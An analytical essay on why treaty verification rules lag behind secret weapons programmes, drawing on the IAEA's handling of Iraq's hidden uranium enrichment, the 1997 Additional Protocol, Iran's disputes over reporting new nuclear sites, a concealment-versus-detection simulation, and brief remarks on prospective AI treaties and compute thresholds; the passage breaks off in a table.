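# Secret AI programmes and the slow updating of treaty verification rules

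## Why a verification rule can fall behind a secret programme

A verification rule is a treaty provision or agreed procedure that sets out what states must declare and what inspectors may measure or visit, so that the parties can check one another's compliance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for instance, obliges all but five of its members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Under its verification rules, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit civilian nuclear plants at intervals, seal containers, install cameras and read operating records.

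A secret programme is work that a party hides because an agreement forbids it or requires the party to declare it. Some cheats lie about a plant that inspectors already visit. Others use a material, method or building that the rules do not mention, so inspectors can do their job properly and find nothing wrong. This gap in the rules stays open until other governments learn of the work, agree on a better rule and get the cheating state to accept it, which can take decades.

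Scholars of emerging technology often attribute this lag to the "pacing problem", in which technology develops quickly and institutions adapt slowly. That is a plausible worry for AI, where systems change within months. It fits the history of arms control less well, because in the best-known cases the hidden technology was older than the rule under which it went undetected.

### Three delays

Discovery delay runs from the start of the hidden activity until other parties have usable evidence of it. Amendment delay runs from that evidence until a changed rule is in force. Acceptance delay runs from then until the rule binds the state of concern, and it may never end, since a state can usually decline an amendment.

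An invented case shows how delays in discovery, amendment and acceptance add up. Suppose forty states agree in 2000 not to make a certain alloy. Every factory that makes it in quantity uses an arc furnace, so the states write a rule requiring each of them to declare its large arc furnaces and let inspectors visit them. In 2003 one member, Arvania, starts making the alloy in electrolytic cells. The drafters knew about this expensive process but left it out because no factory had used it for thirty years. Inspectors visit Arvania's furnaces every year and correctly report no violations there. The programme is discovered in 2009, when an engineer defects with photographs. The other parties then argue over how to define a cell and whose electroplating industries should be inspected, and their revised rule enters into force in 2012. Arvania does not accept it until 2016. Discovery took six years,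 amendment three and acceptance four, so for thirteen years no verification rule binding Arvania covered the cells it was using.

Faster diplomacy would have helped only a little here. If the parties had negotiated in half the time, Arvania would still have had eleven and a half years. A rapid-update mechanism is a procedure that changes a technical rule without a new treaty that every party must ratify. It can shorten amendment and sometimes acceptance, but it would not have shortened the six years before the engineer defected.

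The total is also a kind of upper limit, because it measures how long the activity stays beyond the rule's reach, and other states may stop the activity sooner through sanctions, a bargain or force. Israel, for example, destroyed Syria's undeclared reactor at al-Kibar in 2007 without waiting for a rule change.

### Lists and purposes

Arvania evaded a list-based rule, which covers only the items, substances or quantities it names. A purpose-based rule instead covers anything a state makes or uses for a forbidden purpose, whether or not the rule names it. Under such a rule, the electrolytic cells would have been a violation from the first day.

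A treaty would be hard to verify without a list of what to check, because nobody can measure a factory owner's intentions, and much of the equipment that matters also has legitimate uses. Inspectors can count furnaces, weigh uranium or take a swab from a pipe, and two inspectors who do so should get the same answer. Companies also want to know in advance what they must report, and they can look it up in a list. But cheats can use a published list to work out what inspectors do not look for, and they can stay just below a published threshold.

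Negotiators therefore tend to combine a broad ban defined by purpose with a narrower list to direct the inspectors. This still leaves a gap when a banned weapon is not on the list. The Novichok nerve agents, for example, fell under the ban on chemical weapons while they were missing from its lists.

AI would pose the same choice. Governments might want to ban systems that humans cannot control, but no meter in a data centre can measure controllability. Computing is easier to measure. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of an agreement that caps the computing used to train a new model, with verification that no signatory has exceeded the cap. Computing is usually counted in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the amount above which an AI rule applies is called a compute threshold. Such a threshold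 is a list-based rule with a single number on the list. It is a proxy for danger, and it works only as long as dangerous systems need that much computing.

### What a treaty forbids and what inspectors check

An act can violate a treaty and still fall outside what inspectors routinely check. For example, the final assembly of a nuclear weapon can take place in a small laboratory, whereas enriching uranium or separating plutonium usually takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that this is why monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The IAEA's inspectors focused more narrowly on the sites and materials that states had declared. They largely missed Iraq's clandestine programme, which came to light in 1991, even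 though it had violated the NPT throughout.

In Iraq's case, the rules that fell behind were those on where inspectors could go and what they could ask for. Its conduct was already illegal under the NPT. Until inspection rules like these are updated, other governments depend on satellites, intercepted communications, trade records and defectors.

One remedy is the challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another party's request, whether or not its owner declared it. It can close the gap between what a treaty bans and what inspectors check, if someone suspects a violation and is willing to act on that suspicion in public. Governments have found it hard to agree on such access. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963 could be summed up in one number,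 the yearly quota of on-site inspections. They did not agree on a quota, and that summer they and Britain signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from a distance.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog's article in *Risk Analysis* models the pacing problem mathematically. It simulates a race between technology that helps a state hide a nuclear weapons programme and technology that helps others find it. AI appears mainly as a tool for hiding, because it might replace some of the scarce experts such a programme needs. The simulation does not cover secret AI projects.

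Companies continuously improve software, 3D printing and precision machining because customers pay for them, so Allison and Herzog model the ability to conceal a programme as growing along a smooth S-curve. They argue that governments, by contrast, improve detection in bursts after a scare. Cold War anxiety led to the CORONA spy satellites, and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that consent to it.

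In numbers, concealment starts at 20 points and climbs towards a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g the speed of growth. Detection, D, starts at 50 and stays flat except for a jump of 5 points in year 3 and another of 4 points in year 7. The difference between the two sets the chance that others detect a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

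The chance is close to 100 per cent when detection is well ahead of concealment, 55 per cent when the two are level, and near its floor of 10 per cent when concealment is ten points ahead. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced states has a half per cent chance per year of attempting to build a secret bomb, which gives one attempt every twenty years on average.

The result then depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. If concealment technology doubles every 36 months, this happens after about 6.3 years. For the remaining 3.7 years of the decade, an attempt has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. At 0.05 attempts a year, that gives an expected 0.17 undetected attempts (3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9), or a 16 per cent probability of at least one. With a doubling time of 25 months, concealment overtakes detection in year 4.4, and with 7 months,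 in year 1.1.

Allison and Herzog also tried two variations. In one, governments pay for a "moonshot" in detection, which brings sharper sensors and jumps of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In the other, states notice that hiding has become easy and make up to four times as many attempts. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

| Concealment doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
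|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the bottom row, where growth is fastest, the moonshot delays the crossing only from year 1.1 to about year 1.4. Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world governments would do better to restrain the technology itself, for instance through export controls, or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also found that when concealment grows steeply, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. If that carries over to treaties, a modest reform adopted quickly is more useful than an ambitious one adopted late.

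The assumptions determine the shape of the result. Concealment can rise to 120, while detection reaches 59 by the end of the decade, or 82 with the moonshot, so concealment eventually overtakes detection and the simulation only calculates when. Nobody has measured either index. Allison and Herzog support their rate of attempts with a count of secret programmes that came to light after 1991, which necessarily leaves out any that stayed hidden. Their discussion of sensitivity also contains an error. They write that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own formula the risk would fall by about 6 per cent.

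The smooth curve is also open to dispute. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to work new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier hardware. They reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it, which may be right but is a prediction. In the model, every detection upgrade takes effect everywhere at once, so there is no delay while states accept it, and a state like Arvania could not refuse it.

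Allison and Herzog (2025), in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, an interactive version of the simulation, call it "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". Despite its limits, the simulation is useful for showing what would follow if concealment improved smoothly and detection improved in jumps. It contains no historical evidence on whether past violators escaped detection for that reason.

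### AI diplomacy in December 2026

AI does not yet have a treaty whose verification rules could fall behind. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes no further commitments from the two governments' texts. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

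Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have not yet decided which operations count as major. Their promise is based on the purpose for which AI is used, and it includes no list of what it covers and no provision for inspectors.

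Arrangements inside the United States are voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers of the most capable models may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. In September, six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

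No agreement in force between states both limits AI development and provides for inspection, so a secret AI programme that breaks a treaty remains hypothetical. Such an agreement does not look close, either. In September, Bessent said "We can't pause" on the grounds that China would not, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Trump dismissed global rules at Shenzhen and soon afterwards sounded open to "common guardrails" with China, according to il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia*. There are many proposals, however. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on advanced AI development. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, OpenAI asks for shared capability thresholds and admits that it makes safety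 decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Measuring the lag in real cases

The evidence therefore has to come from older agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, ozone and drugs, and from national rules on AI and its chips. The three delays make it possible to compare cases as different as uranium and refrigerants, though the dates need care, because outsiders usually learn when a hidden activity began only after it has ended, and an intelligence rumour is not yet evidence that a government can show other governments. With national laws and export controls, a government can change its own rule without anyone's ratification. Acceptance then depends on whether other governments follow and whether the companies concerned comply.

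It also matters who revealed the activity. If inspectors found it while applying the existing rule, the rule worked, however slowly, but disclosure by a defector, a foreign intelligence service or a journalist depends on factors that amending the rule cannot control.

The remaining factor is the age of the technology, meaning whether engineers first made the method work before or after negotiators wrote the rule. A method developed after the rule supports the pacing explanation. If the method is older, as Arvania's cells were, the drafters could have covered it but did not, perhaps because they thought it was too expensive for anyone to use, industry objected to the inspections, or they did not want to publicise it.

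## Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment and the nuclear inspection reforms of 1991 to 1997

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for most of the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited twice a year and found nothing wrong. It had ratified the NPT in 1969 and, like every member without nuclear weapons, also had to sign an agreement on safeguards, meaning the IAEA's inspections and the accounting behind them. These agreements follow the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

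Its first two paragraphs are very broad. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to apply them.

The procedures further down are much narrower, and they shaped what inspectors did. The state divides its plants into accounting areas, keeps a ledger for each, and sends the IAEA reports based on the ledgers. Inspectors compare the reports with the ledgers, measure the material and take samples. The IAEA then states how much material in each area it cannot account for, and how accurate that figure is. On a routine visit, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance. The IAEA must also keep its requests for information and its routine inspections to a minimum.

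Mines and ore plants are exempt from nuclear material accounting, and small quantities of nuclear material are exempt on request. In practice, states also did not have to report research that used no nuclear material, or trade in nuclear equipment.

Safeguards staff distinguish the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if everything on it is where the state says it is, in the stated amount, and complete if the state has left nothing off. Stocktaking tests correctness well. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that no state has diverted a significant amount of declared material under an NPT agreement. But stocktaking is a poor test of completeness because inspectors measure only the material a state has listed.

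### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq's declared nuclear facilities were all at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad. They consisted of two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, and took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* by Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspection teams. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of training interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, former inspectors say that visits took place in April and November and that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other purposes in between.

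Khidir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear physicist who later defected, said Iraqi staff rehearsed their answers for days before these visits and led inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret buildings, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Iraq also knew the procedures well because an Iraqi physicist had worked as an IAEA inspector. After the inspection of November 1990, Iraq planned to seize the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors had just checked and prepare it for a bomb by April 1991, but the war over Kuwait intervened.

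Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, scientists separated a few grams of plutonium and worked on several ways of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Iraq later set up bigger undeclared sites in other parts of the country, including electromagnetic enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, a centrifuge plant at Al Furat and a weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. Not all of them were working by 1991.

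Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but much of the programme was within the rules. Iraq made more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border, and did not have to report it because it was not yet pure enough for full safeguards to begin. Workshops that made parts for enrichment machines handled no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to declare them either. It had no firm duty to declare its unfinished plants until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Foreign companies supplied much of the equipment, and their governments had no duty to tell the IAEA.

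The accounts differ on whether Iraq declared its imported uranium. Thorne writes that Iraq had never reported nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues say that Iraq properly declared the concentrate from Niger and Portugal. They may mean different shipments, and they agree about the uranium Iraq produced itself.

### The inspections of May to July 1991

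Iraq's defeat in early 1991 gave inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement contains. Under the ceasefire terms, they could go anywhere at any time and ask to see any document or person. UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to declare everything it had that was usable for nuclear weapons. Iraq at first denied having any weapons-usable material. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports, records that Iraq's second declaration, on 27 April, left out all the enrichment plants.

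The first team worked in Iraq from 14 to 22 May. Governments had passed on some intelligence, including a suggestion to look for centrifuges at Tarmiya, which at least one government had suspected before the war. At Tuwaitha, the inspectors found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment and in places wrecked further. At Tarmiya, they noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. They photographed the site without knowing what it was for.

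Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away as soon as the inspection team left. When veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, saw the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, they recognised the layout from their own wartime plant. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation, which the Manhattan Project had used in the 1940s.

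A second team arrived on 22 June to look for the magnets. Guards kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then went unannounced to another camp, where the equipment had been traced. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July, under growing international pressure, Iraq declared three enrichment methods: electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical.

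The inspectors used national intelligence to decide where to look, then gathered the proof themselves. Besides taking the photographs, they collected wipe samples from surfaces at Tarmiya and found traces of nuclear material that a purely electrical factory would not have had.

The defectors' role in these months is harder to establish. Thorne writes only that information about the electromagnetic programme "surfaced" between the first two inspections. A former weapons inspector in the PNNL interviews calls the defectors' contribution tremendously important but probably a limited share of the whole. The best-known defector, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, left Iraq in August 1995. His departure led Iraq to release much more information about its centrifuges and weapon design, but by then inspectors had known about the electromagnetic plants for four years.

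### A method from the 1940s

The United States abandoned electromagnetic separation soon after the Second World War, once it had a better process, and later declassified much of the documentation. According to the Middle East Policy Council, neither the US nor the Soviet government believed that any country would base a bomb programme on this method. Intelligence agencies also assumed that they would easily spot plants that needed so much space and electricity.

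The method was thus more than 25 years older than the 1972 agreement. Its age misled foreign analysts but made little difference to how the rules applied. INFCIRC/153's definition of a nuclear facility includes any "isotope separation plant", whatever the process, so there is no list of enrichment methods with gaps for a state to exploit. Tarmiya escaped inspection because routine inspectors had no right to go there, and a plant using a new method would have escaped for the same reason.

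Iraq's more modern method, the centrifuge, was easier to notice because Iraq sought parts abroad, and other governments were tracking and blocking some of these purchases in the year before the war. Iraqi engineers made most of the electromagnetic equipment themselves, although they imported specialised power supplies. A former inspector in the PNNL interviews says that almost nobody outside the core group seems to have known about the electromagnetic work.

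Thorne objects to calling the process obsolete. He argues that computers and particle accelerators had improved enormously in 46 years and could transform it for a state that did not mind the cost. Rosenthal and colleagues add that enrichment and plutonium technology became cheaper and more accessible after 1970, which weakened the original case for leaving some material outside safeguards. Both points support the pacing explanation, but the change was gradual, and governments had about twenty years to revise the agreement.

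### Did the 1972 agreement already allow enough?

One could argue that the rules were adequate and that the IAEA failed to use them. Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 allows special inspections, in which the IAEA may seek access to further information or places if the information from the state and from routine visits is "not adequate" for it to do its job. This resembles a challenge inspection, except that the agency makes the request. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states that oversees the agency, can demand access without delay and report a refusal to the Security Council. On this view, the IAEA could have asked to see Tarmiya in the 1980s.

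Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues from his experience as an inspector that the agency has in practice lost this right by not using it for about fifty years. He counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992, which the Romanian government itself requested, and North Korea in 1993.

The IAEA also neglected other powers. Its inspectors had a continuing right to check that a plant still matched its declared design, but they rarely did. Nobody at the agency systematically read open sources, which by the late 1980s contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges. The agreement also allowed "other objective methods" of proven feasibility, a phrase broad enough to cover the surface samples that the IAEA first used in 1991. Such samples might have revealed some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, which took place next door to inspected buildings.

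Special inspections, however, were much harder to obtain than paragraph 73 suggests. The agency had to consult the state first and normally needed its agreement. To overrule a refusal, the Director General had to bring the Board a compelling case, which required evidence about a particular place. Routine inspections were not designed to produce such evidence, and governments that had some did not share it. Kelley writes that the United States knew Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on the pre-war suspicions about Tarmiya even if it had been told of them. The former weapons inspector in the PNNL interviews thinks that better use of existing powers would have revealed part of the programme, but that "only a change in the rights could have made the difference".

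North Korea soon tested the IAEA's power to carry out special inspections. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign, but the IAEA's samples showed that there had been several. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised buildings that appeared to store waste from the separation. Hans Blix, the Director General, requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The Board demanded one within three months, and North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Security Council could not make it comply either. Under the old agreement, the IAEA had exposed a false declaration but could not get inspectors into the two buildings.

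The objection therefore holds for Tuwaitha, where the IAEA could have inspected more thoroughly with the powers it had. It is much weaker for the plants elsewhere, because the agency would have needed information that nobody was obliged to provide.

### Programme 93+2

In the autumn of 1991 Blix expanded his advisory group on safeguards from 14 members to 20 and asked it for proposals. The group reported in April 1993, and in December the Board endorsed a plan to work out the technical, financial and legal consequences. Richard Hooper, who managed the work, explains in the PNNL interviews that it was called Programme 93+2 because the agency meant to finish within two years, before the NPT conference of spring 1995. The work took longer, partly because the IAEA had to separate what it could do under existing agreements from what needed new legal authority. The table draws on the history by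 Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Measure | Legal basis | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design information on new plants | Existing agreements | 1992 |
| Reports on exports of nuclear equipment | Voluntary | 1993 |
| Environmental samples wherever inspectors already had access | Existing agreements | 1995 |
| Environmental samples at other places | New protocol | 1997 |
| Access to every building on a declared site | New protocol | 1997 |
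| Information on mines, manufacturing and research without nuclear material | New protocol | 1997 |

Inspectors had tried out environmental sampling in Iraq, wiping surfaces to collect particles. A laboratory analyses the particles individually, which can show that someone has handled undeclared nuclear material nearby. Intelligence services had used the method before the IAEA did. It needed no new treaty, but the Board's 1995 decision covered only places that inspectors could already visit.

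The Board set up a committee in June 1996 to negotiate the remaining measures, and 61 states sent representatives to its first session in July, according to the IAEA. The committee completed the text in April 1997, and the Board approved it in May as the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the quick finish to five years of preparation, American leadership and worry about North Korea. Iraq's lack of influence on the talks after its defeat also helped.

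Governments that wanted to spare their industries won concessions in the protocol. Annex I lists the kinds of manufacturing that a state must report, and Annex II lists the equipment and materials whose export it must report. Neither includes dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses, although Hooper recalls that much of the equipment behind Iraq's programme was dual-use. The IAEA had also proposed that states report imports, but the protocol requires regular reports only of exports.

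Under the protocol, inspectors can visit every building on a declared site, so they could have entered the secret laboratories at Tuwaitha. Elsewhere, the IAEA needs an unanswered question or an inconsistency in what the state has reported before it can gain access. Tarmiya might still have gone uninspected until somebody gave the agency a reason to ask about it. Press accounts sometimes describe the protocol as access anywhere at any time, which the former weapons inspector in the PNNL interviews calls misleading.

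### Changing the protocol's lists

The drafters allowed for the lists to go out of date. Under Article 16, the Board can amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts open to all member states, and the change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. This rapid-update mechanism covers only the two lists. The rules on access are in the main text, and the IAEA cannot change them for a state without that state's consent.

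The Board appears never to have used this procedure. The IAEA's web page for the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* lists corrections from 1998 and no later revision. Annex II reproduces the list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, was using in 1993. If the Board has not revised the annex, states still report their exports against a list more than thirty years old.

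### Who has accepted the protocol

A state can refuse the protocol and remain in good standing under the NPT. Hiroshima for Peace reports that a 2023 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference calls the choice "the sovereign decision of any State". The report also quotes the complaint that non-nuclear states should not be asked for more while the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. India and the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT also had protocols in force, bringing the total to 143. NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes that these six states' protocols differ considerably from the model. Another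 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol.

Some of the states without an additional protocol have substantial nuclear industries. In March 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear members of the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility and no additional protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Of the six, only Mexico had brought one into force by the end of 2024. Algeria had signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran applied the protocol for a time without ratifying it and told the IAEA in February 2021 that it would stop, according to the American television station KVIA.

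*Good News From Iraq* (Goldschmidt and Dalton, 2012) adds Syria to the list of states that have not joined. It also notes that Egyptian officials have long said they will not ratify until Israel joins the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. A quicker amendment procedure would not change Egypt's position.

### The delays in Iraq's case

Inspectors had proof of Iraq's electromagnetic separation programme by July 1991, nine years after Iraq began to explore the method. The count could start later, because research without nuclear material was not a breach, but Iraq produced its first small quantities of enriched uranium by this method in 1987, four years before anyone exposed the programme.

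Amending the inspection rules took almost six and a half years, from July 1991 until 12 December 1997, when the protocol came into force in Australia, the first country to sign one. Partial reforms under existing agreements came sooner, in 1992 and 1995.

Iraq took another fifteen years to accept the new rule. Goldschmidt and Dalton reported Iraq's ratification in November 2012, thirty years after the hidden work began. Inspectors had finished destroying most of the programme by November 1992, so the plants that prompted the rule had been gone for twenty years when it bound Iraq.

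## Iran and the rule on declaring new nuclear sites

The quickest reform after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was exposed changed the deadline for telling the IAEA about a new plant. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors moved it from 180 days before nuclear material arrives to when a state decides to build. Iran did not accept the change until 2003, after a secret enrichment plant there was exposed, and in 2007 it announced a return to the old rule.

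### Two versions of Code 3.1

A safeguards agreement leaves many practical details to a second document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the state agrees with the IAEA. Code 3.1 of that document sets when the state must send design information, the description of a new plant that the agency needs to plan its inspections. Article 42 of Iran's agreement requires this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters the plant and leaves the exact time limit to the Subsidiary Arrangements.

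The 1976 version of the code normally let a state wait to declare a new plant until 180 days before the first nuclear material was due. James Acton, writing in 2009 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains that this gave the IAEA too little time to prepare. It also let a state caught building a plant in secret claim that it had been planning to declare it on time. Under the 1992 version, usually called modified Code 3.1, the state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction, whichever comes first. It must then send fuller information as design and construction proceed. Failing to report a plant during construction is therefore a violation in itself, and nobody has to prove what the plant is for.

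The Board could act quickly because national parliaments do not ratify Subsidiary Arrangements. It changed the standard text without amending the NPT or any safeguards agreement, at most a year and a half after inspectors had proof of Iraq's electromagnetic plants, whereas the Additional Protocol took until 1997. But each state still had to accept the new text by exchanging letters with the agency. The Board could ask Iran to do this but could not compel it, and Iran kept the 1976 text for another eleven years.

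### Natanz and the letter of February 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz, according to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a monograph from FDD, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran. The IAEA's Director General asked Iran's vice president about the reports in September. They agreed on a visit, which was delayed from October to 21 February 2003.

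During the visit, Iran declared two plants at Natanz. Both were to use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes in uranium gas. One was a pilot plant, where workers had installed the casings of just over 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges. The other was a commercial plant, still under construction, with room for more than 50,000.

Iran had kept both plants secret, but it may have missed the reporting deadline for only one of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board that June, gives the pilot plant's planned start as June 2003. If uranium was due to arrive then, the 180-day deadline had passed in December 2002, about two months before Iran declared the plant. The commercial plant was not due to receive nuclear material in the near future, so Iran was still within the deadline under the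 1976 code. The failures listed in the report mostly concerned 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting them, and the places where it had stored and processed them.

Iran accepted the modified code in a letter of 26 February 2003. From then on, it had to report any new nuclear facility when it decided to build one. This duty did not cover a workshop in Tehran where Iran had made centrifuge parts or a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors use, because neither counted as a nuclear facility. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take swabs at the workshop, arguing that only a state with an Additional Protocol in force had to allow it.

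### The suspension of 2007

On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council adopted another resolution against Iran's nuclear programme. Five days later Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified code and would "revert" to the 1976 version. The legal reason Iran gave in its letter was that its parliament had not ratified the modified code, which Iran had accepted in 2003. A government spokesman quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Iran* said that the suspension was a response to the latest sanctions and would last until the Security Council returned Iran's case to the IAEA.

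The agency asked Iran the next day to reconsider. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) bases the agency's legal position on Article 39 of Iran's agreement, under which neither side can change agreed Subsidiary Arrangements alone. The agreement also contains no procedure for suspending them. Acton's point that such arrangements do not need a parliament's approval seems a sufficient answer to Iran's objection about the missing ratification. That objection would also cast doubt on the 1976 text that Iran wanted to restore, since that was a subsidiary arrangement too.

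Even so, the objection showed a drawback of updating rules quickly. The Board could change the rule quickly because no parliament had to vote on it, and Iran then cited the lack of a vote as its reason for dropping the rule.

Experts outside the IAEA disagreed about how far the Subsidiary Arrangements bind a state. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), Acton regards them as contracts between the agency and the state, while the international lawyer Dan Joyner concludes that they may have no legal force.

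In March 2009, the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but he found it difficult to conclude that this conduct broke the safeguards agreement itself (*Statement by the Legal Adviser*, 2009). Article 42 is broadly worded, and the agency had treated the 180-day rule as satisfying it for about two decades. He also noted that more than 60 states with little or no nuclear material were not yet bound by anything like the modified code, because their agreements followed an older standard text.

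The Legal Adviser was firmer about access. Iran had stopped inspectors from checking the design of a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that the visit was premature under the old code. He replied that Code 3.1 governs when a state sends information, while the right to verify that information comes from the safeguards agreement and continues throughout construction. He concluded that Iran's refusal was inconsistent with the agreement.

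### Fordow and the disputed start date

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow near the city of Qom. Iran interpreted the rules to mean that this was early notice, because the plant had not yet received any nuclear material, but the IAEA considered it late because Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it.

Iran's defence depends partly on when it decided to build the plant. Acton's article for the Carnegie Endowment cites an American claim that work on the site began before March 2007. If so, Iran was hiding the plant while it still said it followed the modified code, and the later suspension could not excuse that. If Iran decided to build only after the suspension, the case depends on whether the suspension was valid, and Acton argues that it was not. The old code would have let Iran wait until six months before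 the first uranium arrived to declare the plant, whenever it had decided to build.

### Extra inspection rights from 2016 to 2021

The nuclear deal of July 2015 settled the dispute for a time without deciding who was right. Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its programme and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, when the earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021). Iran resumed applying the modified code and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could also visit the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, which an ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover.

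The United States left the deal in May 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the modified code and the protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the centrifuge workshops. In a statement carried by its state news agency (IRNA, 2024), Iran described all three as voluntary measures under the deal and said it had a right to end them once the other side had failed to keep its commitments. That description is reasonable for the workshop visits, which existed only because of the deal. The IAEA rejects it for the modified code, because Iran had accepted the code in 2003, twelve years before the deal.

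| Period | Did Iran claim to apply the modified code? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to February 2003 | No | It had not accepted the code |
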